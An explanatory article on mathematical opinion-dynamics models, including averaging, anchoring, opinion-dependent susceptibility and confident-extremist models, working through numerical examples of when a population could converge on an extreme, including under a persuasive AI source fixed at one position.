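# Opinion-dependent susceptibility and AI persuasion: could persuasive AI bring a polarised population to agree on an extreme?

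## How do models of opinion change work, and what is susceptibility?

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how people's opinions change as they influence one another. Researchers write a rule for how one person reacts to the views of others, apply it repeatedly to everyone in a group, and work out where the group ends up. The classic rules mostly lead to agreement somewhere within the range of opinions the group started with. In some newer models, a person's susceptibility, meaning how easily they are influenced, depends on the opinion they already hold. Under certain conditions, these models predict that a whole population will end up agreeing on an extreme position. This prediction is of practical interest because AI systems that can argue for a position in conversation might push a population toward such an extreme.

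### Opinions as numbers

An opinion in these models is a number that represents a person's position on one question. A common scale runs from -1 (full opposition) through 0 (neutrality) to +1 (full support), though some authors use 0 to 1. Surveys have their own scales. *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), mentions the European Social Survey's eleven points, from 0 to 10. An answer of 6 there corresponds to +0.2 on the scale from -1 to +1. The review also points out that people may express a more extreme or a milder opinion in public than they hold in private, so it matters which of the two a number records.

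An influence weight is the share of attention that one person gives to another. People also give some weight to themselves, and the weights each person gives sum to 1. The group can be drawn as a network, with an arrow for every weight above zero. Influence can run in only one direction, as when a columnist influences thousands of readers but never hears from them.

### The DeGroot model

The simplest rule is repeated averaging. The social psychologist John French proposed a version in 1956, as a way to measure a person's power over a group, and the statistician Morris DeGroot gave it its general form in 1974, as a procedure by which experts could pool their probability estimates. At each step, everyone's new opinion is the weighted average of the opinions they attend to, their own included:

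xᵢ(t + 1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at step t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j.

A three-person network from Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, shows how this works. Suppose the three people, Ana, Ben and Cleo, are discussing a ban on cars in the town centre. At each step, Ana gives half the weight to her own opinion and half to Ben's. Ben gives a third to each person's opinion. Cleo gives half to her own and half to Ben's, so she and Ana influence each other only through him. Ana starts at 0.8, Ben at 0.6 and Cleo, who opposes the ban outright, at -1. After one step, Ana is at (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7, Ben at (0.8 + 0.6 - 1)/3 = 0.13 and Cleo at (0.6 - 1)/2 = -0.2. After four steps they are at 0.26, 0.20 and 0.14, and all three eventually settle at 0.2.

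An average cannot lie outside the numbers that go into it, so the highest opinion in the group never rises and the lowest never falls. Everyone else also keeps pulling the people at the two ends inwards, directly or through a chain of others, so the group moves towards agreement. In this group, the distance between Ana and Cleo halves at every step, from 1.8 to 0.9 to 0.45 and on towards zero.

One weighted average of the three opinions stays the same at every step. It is twice Ana's opinion plus three times Ben's plus twice Cleo's, all divided by 7. At the start it is (1.6 + 1.8 - 2)/7 = 0.2, and after one step it is (1.4 + 0.4 - 0.4)/7, which is again 0.2. Since the three opinions converge on a single value, that value must be 0.2. The fractions 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7 are what French meant by social power, the share of each person's starting opinion in the final one. Ben has the most because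 both of the others listen to him. Every connected group has such fractions. A person's power is the sum, over everyone who listens to them (including themselves), of the listener's power multiplied by the weight the listener gives them.

A group can reach consensus without being fully connected. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that if everyone gives some weight to their own opinion, the group reaches consensus from every possible start exactly when at least one person's influence reaches all the others. Without self-weight, opinions can oscillate forever, as when two people who each adopt the other's view swap opinions at every step. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020), a survey, reports a test due to Berger that covers both cases by checking whether, after some number of rounds, at least one person's starting opinion contributes to everyone's current opinion.

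Real societies are connected in this sense, yet their members do not all agree. In the 1960s, the psychologist Robert Abelson noticed that very different models all ended in universal agreement, and he wondered "what on earth one must assume" to produce the lasting division into two camps that field studies kept finding.

### Susceptibility

One candidate is that people do not take in everything they hear. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete-Time Polar Opinion Dynamics with Susceptibility*, rewrite DeGroot's rule as a person's old opinion plus an influence, where the influence is the distance from the old opinion to the weighted average. They then let the person accept only a part of it:

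new opinion = old opinion + λ × (weighted average - old opinion)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is a person's susceptibility, the fraction of the influence on them that they accept in one step. In the first round Cleo is at -1 and faces an average of -0.2, so the influence on her is +0.8. With a susceptibility of 1 she moves all the way to -0.2, as in DeGroot's model. With 0.5 she moves to -0.6, and with 0 she never moves.

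Partial acceptance does not solve Abelson's puzzle. If all three have a susceptibility of 0.5, they take longer to agree but still agree on 0.2. Unequal susceptibilities shift the outcome towards the position of the least susceptible person. If Ana and Ben accept everything and Cleo's susceptibility is 0.5, the group settles at -0.07; if hers is 0.25, it settles at -0.35. If hers is 0, she never moves, and the other two eventually join her at -1. A single immovable person whose influence reaches everyone therefore brings the whole group to that person's position. Two immovable people with different positions keep the group divided, with the others spread between them.

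Each person's susceptibility is constant here. Liu and colleagues then let it vary with the person's current opinion, which creates other ways for a population to agree on an extreme.

### Anchoring: the Friedkin-Johnsen model

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen found a more durable source of disagreement in 1990. In their model people never quite let go of the opinion they started with. The part of the new opinion that does not come from the group comes from that first opinion:

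new opinion = λ × weighted average + (1 - λ) × first opinion

This formula is almost the same as the previous one, but uses "first" in place of "old". Under the earlier rule, a person with low susceptibility moves slowly but can drift any distance given enough time, whereas the new rule keeps pulling an anchored person back toward their first opinion, however long the discussion goes on.

With a susceptibility of 0.5 for everyone, the three people's opinions now settle at 0.66, 0.38 and -0.54. Cleo, for example, stays at -0.54 because the opinions she attends to, Ben's and her own, then average -0.08. Her next opinion is halfway between that average and her starting opinion of -1, which is -0.54 again.

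| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting opinion | 0.80 | 0.60 | -1.00 |
| DeGroot, after one step | 0.70 | 0.13 | -0.20 |
| DeGroot, after two steps | 0.42 | 0.21 | -0.03 |
| DeGroot, in the long run | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Susceptibility 0.5, no anchoring, in the long run | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, susceptibility 0.5, in the long run | 0.66 | 0.38 | -0.54 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, susceptibility 0.9, in the long run | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.01 |

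Even the weak anchoring in the last row leaves a gap of about a third of a point between Ana and Cleo. Some disagreement has to remain. If everyone agreed on some value c, an anchored person's next opinion would be a mixture of c and their first opinion, which equals c only if their first opinion was also c. So a group with two anchored members who started in different places can never reach consensus, though some of its members may end up agreeing with one another. For the same reason, a group can't reach consensus at +1 if even one anchored member started elsewhere. Whether persuasion, by AI or anyone else, could bring a population to an extreme therefore depends in large part on how firmly real people are anchored.

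The Friedkin-Johnsen model has better experimental support than its rivals. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites a statement by Friedkin and Francesco Bullo that no other model of this kind has been tested in a sustained series of experiments with human subjects. Friedkin co-invented the model, but *Dynamics of opinion polarization* (Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2022) also calls it the only validated model of the averaging type. The tests they cite involved small and medium-sized groups, some of which mixed people and AI systems. Nobody has run an equivalent experiment on a country, and Starnini and colleagues describe data on opinions as sparse compared with the number of models.

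### Bounded confidence and other rules

Disagreement can also last because people listen only to those who already think much as they do. In the Hegselmann-Krause model, everyone averages the opinions within a fixed limit of their own. In the Deffuant-Weisbuch model, people meet in random pairs and move closer only if their opinions differ by less than the limit. With a limit of 0.5, Ana and Ben would settle at 0.7 and Cleo would stay at -1, because both of them are more than 0.5 away from her. In large populations with evenly spread opinions, the Deffuant-Weisbuch model produces full agreement if the limit exceeds half the length of the scale, and separate clusters if it is well below that.

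All these rules average opinions, so they cannot move anyone beyond the most extreme opinion already present. A population can therefore converge on +1 only if someone, or some outside source, is at +1 from the start. Starnini and colleagues describe two mechanisms without this limit. In one, people move away from opinions too far from their own. In the other, any argument for a side moves the listener towards that side, so a firm supporter who hears a mild supporter becomes firmer, whereas averaging would make the firm supporter milder.

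### Consensus, extremes and polarisation

Consensus means that everyone holds the same opinion, whatever that opinion is. Surveys never find exact agreement, so in practice researchers count opinions that lie close together as consensus. Consensus at an extreme means that everyone's opinion converges to the same end of the scale. A polarised population has two camps near opposite ends.

The standard deviation, a measure of spread, separates these cases well. On the scale from -1 to +1 it is 0 for any consensus, 1 for a population split evenly between the two ends, and 0.58 for opinions spread evenly along the scale. Of the six polarisation indices that Biondi and colleagues collected, three depend on how far opinions lie from one another or from their mean, and three on how far they lie from neutral. The three based on distance from neutral give a population split between -1 and +1 the same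 score as one that is unanimous at +1. If a divided country came to agree on an extreme, its polarisation would fall to zero by the first kind of measure and stay at the maximum by the second. Psychologists use "group polarization" to mean that a group which already leans one way leans further that way after discussion, which is closer to consensus at an extreme than to a split.

All of this concerns positions on issues. Political scientists use the term affective polarisation for the dislike that members of one camp feel for the other. This dislike is tied more to identities such as party membership than to the content of opinions, and two groups can loathe each other while differing little on policy. A model with one number per person does not represent such feelings. A change in people's opinions on an issue, in the model or in an experiment, is therefore not evidence that they feel differently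 about their opponents.

The symbol λ has opposite meanings in two kinds of model. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model it stands for susceptibility. In the kinetic-exchange models, which physicists adapted from the theory of gases, it stands for conviction, the share of an opinion that a person keeps in an encounter. A value of 0.9 therefore describes a very open person in the first and a very stubborn one in the second. The values are easy to mix up even within one text. Proskurnikov and Tempo write that the Friedkin-Johnsen model turns into DeGroot's when every λ is 0, but in their own equation this happens when every λ is 1. The name "Friedkin-Johnsen" is also ambiguous. Biondi and colleagues found three variants in use under it, and the most popular has no separate number for susceptibility.

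### Why researchers apply these models to AI

As early as 1968, Michael Taylor added "communication sources" to an averaging model to represent outside persuaders such as newspapers and broadcasters. These sources influence people but never change their own position. Each person in Taylor's model has a separate number for how strongly each source influences them. Several sources with different positions typically keep the population divided.

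An AI system can take the place of such a source. A language model can hold separate conversations with millions of people at once, answering each person's objections while arguing for the same position, which would give that position some weight in nearly everyone's average. A broadcaster also reaches millions of people but cannot answer their objections, and a canvasser who can answer them appears in the influence weights of a few hundred people at most.

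## When does opinion-dependent susceptibility lead to consensus at an extreme?

Suppose susceptibility falls to zero at one end of the scale and nowhere else. Then a single person who starts exactly at that end can bring a whole connected group there. If nobody starts exactly there, the group settles short of the end, and a large group with only a few extreme members settles far short of it.

### From congruity to susceptibility functions

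The idea that extreme attitudes resist change is older than the models that use it. In 1955 the psychologists Charles Osgood and Percy Tannenbaum proposed the principle of congruity, which describes what happens when someone with feelings about both a source and a topic hears the source praise or attack the topic. Both attitudes shift until they fit together, and the more extreme one shifts less. Suppose someone rates a senator at +3 and a new tax at -1, on a scale from -3 to +3, and then hears the senator praise the tax. By Osgood and Tannenbaum's formula, both ratings end at +2, so the tax's rating rises by three points and the senator's falls by one.

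McEwen tested the principle in a thesis and found that it predicted attitudes to the topic better when the message was as intense as the topic. A listener's openness to persuasion may therefore depend on the wording of the message as well as on their current opinion.

Resistance in the 1955 formula is relative and never total. If the same person had rated the tax at -3, the formula would move both ratings to 0, even though they started at opposite ends of the scale. Later models assume that people at the ends cannot be moved, and their most striking results depend on that assumption.

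Amelkin, Bullo and Singh (2017), in *Polar Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, brought the idea into a network model by making a person's susceptibility depend on their current opinion, so that someone neutral may be malleable while an extremist is strongly committed. They had in mind contests between two poles, such as Democrats against Republicans or iOS against Android. Opinions in their model change continuously. Liu and colleagues built a version with separate time steps, reasoning that people change their minds only from time to time, and let the influence weights vary over time. They left one of the three susceptibility functions for later work, and Ye, Liu and Anderson studied it in *Opinion Dynamics with State-Dependent Susceptibility to Influence* (2018).

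### Three susceptibility functions

The stepwise rule replaces the constant susceptibility λ with a function f of the person's current opinion. For person i:

xᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ(t) + f(xᵢ(t)) × [wᵢ₁(x₁(t) - xᵢ(t)) + … + wᵢₙ(xₙ(t) - xᵢ(t))]

The bracket equals the weighted average minus the old opinion. The rule has no anchoring.

| Current opinion | -1 | -0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
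| Stubborn positives, f(x) = (1 - x)/2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Stubborn neutrals, f(x) = x² | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Stubborn extremists, f(x) = 1 - x² | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

Stubborn positives resist persuasion more the closer their opinions are to +1. Liu and colleagues motivate this function with juries. Researchers who surveyed criminal jurors after their trials found that those who favoured acquittal were more likely to be extremely stubborn than those who favoured conviction. One suggested reason is the enormous harm a false conviction does to the defendant. If +1 stands for acquittal, jurors become less open to persuasion as they approach it. Liu and colleagues expect the same pattern wherever one outcome has far graver consequences than the other.

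The lower end of the scale can stand for neutrality rather than opposition. Zhai and Zheng (2018), in *Generalized Dynamics in Social Networks With Antagonistic Interactions*, repeat an example from Amelkin and colleagues in which +1 represents aggressive marketing of a smartphone brand and -1 represents neutral marketing.

Stubborn neutrals are harder to persuade the closer they are to the middle, which represents an established norm. On the regulation of nuclear power, for instance, 0 could mean keeping the present rules, +1 tightening them and -1 loosening them. Liu and colleagues point to research on groups that punish members for deviating or press them to conform. They also cite a 1949 study by Ferenc Merei, who found that a group's traditions still strongly influenced its members when a forceful leader tried to change those traditions. In the model, the tradition corresponds to 0 and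 the leader's position to +1 or -1.

Under the "stubborn extremists" function, people are fully open to influence at an opinion of 0 and immovable at both extremes. Ye and colleagues cite Osgood and Tannenbaum, among others, for the observation that people resist change more as their views become more extreme. They consider this function most suitable for topics with two competing positions.

### What the theorems require

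As in the other averaging models, nobody can go beyond the most extreme starting opinion. This is because f(x) is always between 0 and 1, so a person's new opinion lies between their old one and the weighted average.

The network must carry influence from everyone to everyone else, directly or through others, which is more than DeGroot's model needs. Liu and colleagues allow connections to come and go, as long as the connections within every period of some fixed length together link everyone to everyone else in this way. If the period is a week, two neighbours who talk only on Sundays can count as connected. Everyone must also give some weight to their own opinion, and no nonzero weight may fall below a fixed minimum. Ye and colleagues assume a fixed network.

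Under these conditions, the results are as follows.

| | Everyone ends at +1 | Everyone ends at -1 | Other starting opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn positives | If and only if at least one person starts exactly at +1 | If and only if all start at -1 | Consensus between the ends |
| Stubborn neutrals | Only if all start at +1 | Only if all start at -1 | Consensus at 0 if anyone starts at 0; on one side of 0 if all start on that side |
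| Stubborn extremists | If at least one person starts at +1 and nobody at -1 | If at least one person starts at -1 and nobody at +1 | Consensus between the ends if both are empty; lasting disagreement expected if people start at both |

The proof for stubborn positives has two cases. Suppose first that the highest initial opinion is 0.9. Nobody can ever go above it, so everyone's susceptibility stays at 0.05 or more. Every connection therefore keeps transmitting at least a fixed share of influence, and the group converges much as it would under ordinary averaging. Now suppose that one person starts at exactly 1. Their susceptibility is 0, so they never move. The lowest opinion in the group can never fall, and because the network is connected, the people who hold it eventually hear from someone higher and move up. This continues until everyone is arbitrarily close to 1.

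In a connected group, a single immovable person will eventually bring everyone else to their opinion. The susceptibility function determines where on the scale immovable people can be, which is only at +1 for stubborn positives and only at 0 for stubborn neutrals. With stubborn positives, one person at exactly +1 will therefore win over 999 people at -1, because people at -1 are completely open to influence and do not act as a counterweight.

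Stubborn neutrals can lead to different outcomes in continuous time and in discrete steps. Amelkin and colleagues proved that in continuous time, if some people start above 0 and others below it, everyone converges to 0, because opinions slow down as they approach 0 and cannot cross it. In the stepwise version, opinions can jump over 0. Liu and colleagues give the example of four people with equal weights, one at +1 and three at -1. Everyone starts fully open, so after one step all four are at -0.5, and they stay there.

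When extremists are stubborn and there are people at both ends, disagreement lasts in the continuous-time model. Ye and colleagues conjectured the same for the stepwise version. They showed that it has exactly one resting state with all the moderates strictly between the ends, and all their simulations settled, but they did not prove that the model always settles into a resting state.

A person with any susceptibility stops moving only when their opinion equals the weighted average of the opinions of those they attend to. Susceptibility affects how fast the moderates settle, but not where they end up. If everyone gives equal weight to everyone, with three people at +1 and two at -1, all the moderates end at (3 - 2)/5 = 0.2, however many moderates there are.

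*Discrete-Time Polar Opinion Dynamics with Heterogeneous Individuals* (2018) extends the analysis to networks that mix stubborn positives with stubborn extremists. Both kinds of people are immovable at +1, but only stubborn extremists are immovable at -1. Whether opposition to the group's drift towards +1 can last therefore depends on which kind of person holds the opposing opinion, as well as on how extreme it is.

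### Where a group settles when nobody is at an end

Liu and colleagues left open how far each function shifts the consensus. In continuous time, and with weights that stay fixed, a short calculation gives the answer. Opinions now move smoothly instead of in steps:

speed of xᵢ = f(xᵢ) × (weighted average for person i - xᵢ)

The calculation uses a stretched version of the opinion scale. Let g be a function whose slope at every point is 1/f. Where people are stubborn, f is small and g is steep, so a small change in opinion counts as a large change in g. The speed of g(xᵢ) is its slope multiplied by the speed of xᵢ, and f cancels out:

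speed of g(xᵢ) = weighted average for person i - xᵢ

Now multiply each person's equation by that person's social power cᵢ, the share of their starting opinion in the consensus that DeGroot's model would produce, and add up all the equations. In the sum of the weighted averages, Ben's opinion appears once for everyone who listens to him, multiplied by the listener's power and by the weight the listener gives him. These products add up to Ben's own power. The same is true of everyone else, so the first terms add up to c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ. The second terms subtract exactly the same amount. The total speed is zero, which means that

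c₁g(x₁) + c₂g(x₂) + … + cₙg(xₙ)

never changes. If the group reaches consensus at x*, then g(x*) must equal this weighted average as it stood at the start. In DeGroot's model f is 1 and g(x) is simply x, so the consensus is the familiar weighted average of opinions.

For stubborn positives, g(x) = -2 ln(1 - x), where 1 - x is the distance to +1. The distance that remains at consensus is therefore a weighted geometric mean of the distances at the start:

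1 - x* = (1 - x₁)^c₁ × (1 - x₂)^c₂ × … × (1 - xₙ)^cₙ

A geometric mean is a root of the product of its numbers, so it is zero if any of them is zero. This is why one person at exactly +1 is enough for consensus at an extreme.

For stubborn extremists, g is artanh, or half the logarithm of (1 + x)/(1 - x). This fraction is a person's distance from -1 divided by their distance from +1. It is 1 for a neutral person, 19 for a person at 0.9 and 1/19 for a person at -0.9. At consensus, the fraction is the weighted geometric mean of everyone's starting fractions. If one person starts at +1 and another at -1, the formula gives no answer because it multiplies infinity by zero, which fits the lasting disagreement in that case.

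For stubborn neutrals who all start on the same side of 0, g(x) = -1/x, and the consensus is a weighted harmonic mean, which is pulled toward the opinions closest to 0. Three people with equal weights and starting opinions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 settle at 0.23, although their plain average is 0.5.

Suppose three people hold opinions of 0.9, 0 and -0.6 and give equal weight to one another and to themselves. The average of their opinions is 0.10. If they are stubborn positives, their distances to +1 are 0.1, 1 and 1.6. The cube root of the product, 0.16, is 0.54, so they settle at about 0.46. If they are stubborn extremists, the fractions (distance to -1 divided by distance to +1) are 19, 1 and 0.25. The cube root of their product, 4.75, is 1.68, which corresponds to an opinion of about 0.25. Under both rules, the person at 0.9 pulls the others up because that person is the hardest to move. Stubborn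 extremists end lower because the person at -0.6 also resists somewhat.

The stepwise rule gives somewhat higher values, 0.51 and 0.34, from the same start. It holds each person's susceptibility constant during each step, whereas in continuous time susceptibility changes as opinions change. The conserved average is therefore only an approximate guide to the stepwise models, and it is more accurate when people move less in each step.

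Ana, Ben and Cleo, who started at 0.8, 0.6 and -1, settled at 0.2 under DeGroot's rule. As stubborn positives in continuous time, they would settle at 0.48, because Cleo is the most open of the three. As stubborn extremists, they would all end at -1, because Cleo starts there and nobody starts at +1. Both susceptibility functions make people at +1 immovable, but they shift the group's consensus in opposite directions from 0.2.

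Larger groups also usually shift towards the extreme but stop well short of it. Liu and colleagues simulated 30 people with random weights and starting opinions between 0 and 1. Stubborn positives settled closer to 1 than DeGroot's rule predicts, and took longer to settle. If a large group of stubborn positives starts spread evenly between 0 and 1, and everyone has equal power, the formula gives a consensus of 0.63, compared with 0.5 under DeGroot's rule. If they start spread evenly over the whole scale, it gives 0.26 instead of 0.

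Such shifts might partly explain group polarization, the tendency of a group that leans one way to lean further after discussion. *Stubborn extremism as a potential pathway to group polarization* presents simulations in which the stubbornness of extreme opinions is enough to produce this pattern, without the more questionable psychological assumptions of rival explanations. The simulations show that stubbornness could cause group polarization, but not that it does so in real groups.

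The calculation also applies to a polarised population. Suppose 60% of people are at 0.9 and 40% at -0.9, all with equal power. The plain average is 0.18, but with stubborn extremists the population would settle at 0.29. If the camps were at 0.99 and -0.99, the plain average would hardly change, but with stubborn extremists the population would settle at 0.48. The larger camp gains more from its majority as both camps become more extreme, but the consensus is still some way from the extreme.

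### One person at 0.999 and one person at 1

The result changes abruptly when someone's opinion reaches the end of the opinion scale. The next table shows the result for the three people with equal weights when the most extreme person starts closer to +1 and the others still start at 0 and -0.6.

| Most extreme person starts at | DeGroot | Stubborn positives | Stubborn extremists |
|---|---|---|---|
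| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 0.999 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 0.9999 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 1 | 1 |

In a group this small, the approach to +1 looks gradual. For stubborn positives, each extra 9 in one member's starting opinion cuts that member's distance from +1 to a tenth, but the distance between the consensus and +1 shrinks only by a factor of about 2.2, the cube root of ten.

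With 1,000 people, the same change shrinks the distance by a factor of the thousandth root of ten, or about 0.2%. Suppose 999 people are neutral, one is at 0.999, and everyone gives equal weight to everyone. The consensus is then 0.007 for stubborn positives and 0.004 for stubborn extremists. The one extreme person would have to start within about 10⁻³⁰¹ of the end to bring a group of stubborn positives even to 0.5, although everyone ends at 1 if that person starts at exactly 1.

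The person at 0.999 fails because they are slightly open to influence and 999 neutral people keep pulling their opinion down. Under the stepwise rule for stubborn positives, their susceptibility starts at only 0.0005, but it rises as their opinion falls, which makes their opinion fall faster. After 17 steps it has reached 0.43, while the rest of the group has barely moved.

The person at exactly 1 never changes their opinion, but the others move towards it very slowly, because each neutral person gives them only a thousandth of their attention and becomes less open to influence as their own opinion rises. It takes about 2,000 steps to bring the others to 0.5 and about 18,000 to bring them to 0.9. If a step is a day, 18,000 steps is about 49 years. The theorem describes where the group ends up after unlimited time, assuming that the immovable person, the network and the question under discussion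 all stay the same.

With two camps of stubborn extremists, the outcome depends on which camp is exactly at its extreme. If 600 people are at exactly +1 and 400 at exactly -1, nobody ever moves. If the 400 all soften to -0.999, a change too small for any survey to detect, the model predicts that they will eventually join the other camp. With equal weights, they reach the midpoint after six steps. If instead the 600 soften to 0.999 and the 400 stay at -1, everyone ends at -1, even though most people started near +1.

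### What so fragile a condition can mean for people

Nobody can measure whether a person's opinion is exactly 1. If opinions run from -1 to +1, the highest answer on a seven-point survey scale covers roughly everything from 0.7 upwards. It therefore includes both a person at 0.9, who hardly affects a large group, and a person at 1, who determines where the group ends up. *Stubborn extremism as a potential pathway to group polarization* also reports that recording opinions in such categories makes the increase in extremity look larger than it is. So a survey in which many people choose the top answer is not evidence that the condition holds.

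It is more useful to read exactly +1 as a person who will never move on this question. Such people may exist, such as a juror who is certain that the defendant is innocent or a believer who treats a doctrine as beyond discussion. But then immovability matters more than the number, and an equally firm believer in a moderate position would have the same power over the group. The claim that only people at an extreme are immovable is empirical, and each of the three functions has it or its opposite built in as an untested assumption. Read literally, the theorem also implies that one juror completely convinced of innocence will always convert the other eleven if they talk for long enough, but some holdouts give in and some juries never agree.

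A small change to the assumptions can nearly remove the effect in a large group. Suppose that stubborn positives at +1 have a susceptibility of 0.01 instead of 0, so that nobody is immovable, and that susceptibility still falls in a straight line from 1 at the other extreme. One person at exactly +1 among 999 neutral people then brings the consensus only to 0.004. The change matters less in a small group, where people at 1, 0 and -0.6 would still settle at 0.70.

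A weak pull back towards neutrality has a similar effect. In Zhai and Zheng's more general continuous-time model, each person has a "forgetting factor" that multiplies their own opinion, so opinions tend to fade unless others sustain them. With a factor of 1, the model behaves as before. With a factor of 1.1, one person at exactly +1 among 1,000 can hold the others at only about 0.01 if they listen equally to everyone else. Anchoring people to their initial opinions, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, is a further obstacle to consensus at an extreme.

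Zhai and Zheng also allow some people to influence others negatively, so that hearing a view pushes the listener away from it. They prove that in networks where friendly influences dominate by a precise criterion, people can end up on the same side while holding opinions of different strength. They compare this to ten people who all vote for the Green Party but do not support it equally. Such an electorate may agree on a side without agreeing on an extreme.

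The exact condition is therefore a poor description of any large population. A more robust implication of the models is that people who are harder to move have more influence on where a group settles, and that if extreme people are harder to move, the group will settle on a more extreme opinion than its initial average. How much more extreme depends on how many such people there are and how hard they are to move.

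### Confident extremists

Deffuant, Amblard and colleagues (2002), in *How can extremism prevail*, describe another route to an extreme, which does not require anyone to be exactly at the end. They wanted to know how opinions that start out marginal can become the norm in a large population. Their model gives each person an uncertainty as well as an opinion. A person with opinion x and uncertainty u occupies the stretch of the scale from x - u to x + u. People meet in random pairs, and a person's influence on a partner depends on the overlap between their two stretches. If i meets j and the overlap is h, then

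change in xⱼ = μ × (h/uᵢ - 1) × (xᵢ - xⱼ)

The constant μ controls the speed of change. Person j's uncertainty moves towards i's in the same proportion. If the overlap is no larger than uᵢ, i has no influence on j.

Suppose an extremist at 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.1 meets a moderate at 0 with an uncertainty of 1.4. The extremist's stretch, from 0.8 to 1.0, lies inside the moderate's, so the overlap is 0.2 and the term in brackets is 0.2/0.1 - 1 = 1. With μ at 0.5, the moderate moves halfway to the extremist, to 0.45, and the moderate's uncertainty falls from 1.4 to 0.75. The extremist does not move, because the overlap is smaller than the moderate's uncertainty of 1.4. If the moderate's uncertainty had been 0.4, their stretches would not have overlapped and neither would have influenced the other.

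The overlap can never exceed twice the smaller uncertainty, so a person is completely closed to anyone more than twice as uncertain as they are. A range of people can meet this condition, whereas the one it replaces required being exactly at the end of the opinion scale. The extremists in the model can still influence one another, but the moderates cannot move them until the moderates become nearly as confident. Converts who gain that confidence help to persuade the rest.

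Deffuant and colleagues started with opinions spread evenly between -1 and +1 and gave a low uncertainty of 0.1 to the people with the most extreme opinions. The following runs each had 200 people, with equal numbers of extremists at the two ends.

| Uncertainty of moderates | Share of extremists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 96% of the moderates were not drawn to either extreme |
| 1.2 | 25% | 43% of the moderates joined the positive extreme and 56% the negative |
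| 1.4 | 10% | 98% of the moderates joined the negative extreme |
| 1.4 | 10%, with a new random draw | One moderate joined the negative extreme and the rest stayed in the centre |

Confident extremists had little effect on moderates who were fairly sure of their own views. When moderates were much less certain, the population split between the extremes. At still higher uncertainty, almost everyone could end at one extreme, even though it started with no more supporters than the other, a result Deffuant and colleagues had not expected. They interpret high uncertainty as a sign of social, economic or political crisis, when people may be more receptive to confident minorities.

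The last two rows used the same settings, so the difference between moderation and extremism was due to chance. In a mathematical version of the model without random encounters, a perfectly even starting population produced a symmetric outcome, but within the same range of settings any slight imbalance led the population to one extreme. Deffuant and colleagues also ran 84,000 simulations with 1,000 people each, varying the number and confidence of the extremists, the balance between the two ends, the uncertainty of the moderates and the speed of change. Changing the extremists' confidence or the speed moved the boundaries between the outcomes, but the overall pattern stayed similar.

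The large number of simulations makes these boundaries look more certain than they are. Two later, independent implementations of the same model, one in Java and one in Python, produced results that closely matched each other but differed considerably from the published ones. The exact values at which a population tips to one side are therefore a weak basis for any claim about a real society.

Network structure also matters. In the 2002 simulations, anyone could meet anyone. In *The role of network topology on extremism propagation*, Amblard and Deffuant later studied the drift to a single extreme when social networks restrict who can meet whom. Other simulations of extremism on networks found this drift more likely when short chains of acquaintances link every pair of people, because a confident minority can then reach the rest of the population before separate local clusters form.

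## What changes when an AI system joins the network?

An AI system that always argues for +1, and that everyone listens to, would eventually bring even a population of ordinary averagers to +1, without any stubborn positives or stubborn extremists. Opinion-dependent susceptibility changes how long this takes and who can resist it. In models where the AI acts less directly, by editing the messages people send one another or reporting the average opinion, the population usually settles short of an extreme.

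### A fixed source at +1

Suppose each person gives an influence weight of 0.1 to an AI whose opinion is fixed at +1 and divides the other 0.9 between their own opinion and other people's. Let D be the largest distance between anyone's opinion and +1. With full susceptibility, everyone's next opinion is within 0.9 × D of +1, because the AI is already at +1 and no person is further away than D. The largest distance therefore shrinks by at least a tenth at every step, whatever the network looks like. Even if some people start at -1, everyone is within 0.01 of +1 after 51 steps.

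Proskurnikov and Tempo call such a source a stubborn agent. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) proves that when such agents influence a group without anchoring, everyone else's starting opinions eventually stop mattering. This holds even if the AI reaches most people only through others, but the process can then be extremely slow. If 1,000 people all start at 0 and listen equally to one another, and only one of them listens to the AI, with a weight of 0.1, the group needs about 46,000 steps (126 years at one step a day) to come within 0.01 of +1.

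To see what a susceptibility function adds, take one person who starts at 0, gives the AI a weight of 0.1 and keeps 0.9 for their own opinion. The rule from Liu and colleagues becomes

new opinion = old opinion + f(old opinion) × 0.1 × (1 - old opinion)

| Steps needed to reach | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant full susceptibility, f = 1 | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| Stubborn extremist, f(x) = 1 - x² | 8 | about 50 | a little over 500 |
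| Stubborn positive, f(x) = (1 - x)/2 | 20 | about 180 | about 2,000 |

With full susceptibility, the distance to +1 shrinks by a tenth at each step, so just under 1% of it remains after 44 steps. A stubborn positive at distance d has a susceptibility of d/2, so each step covers only 0.05 × d². Both the remaining distance and the susceptibility shrink as the person approaches +1. A stubborn extremist close to +1 has a susceptibility of about 2d, four times that of a stubborn positive at the same distance, and so needs about a quarter of the time.

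If each step is one day, the fully susceptible person is within 0.01 of +1 after six weeks and the stubborn positive person after five and a half years. Getting ten times closer, to 0.999, takes the first person 22 more days and the second another 49 years. Most of this time is spent on a change too small for any survey to detect. Stubbornness near +1 helps a group of people reach an extreme on their own, but it slows the last part of the change when an AI is moving them towards that extreme.

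### Who can hold out

A stubborn extremist at exactly -1 has a susceptibility of 0, so even an AI two points away never moves them. This resistance is as fragile as the condition for consensus without an AI, because a stubborn extremist who starts at -0.999 and listens only to the AI passes the midpoint after 25 steps. A stubborn positive at -1 is completely open to influence and passes the midpoint after 10 steps.

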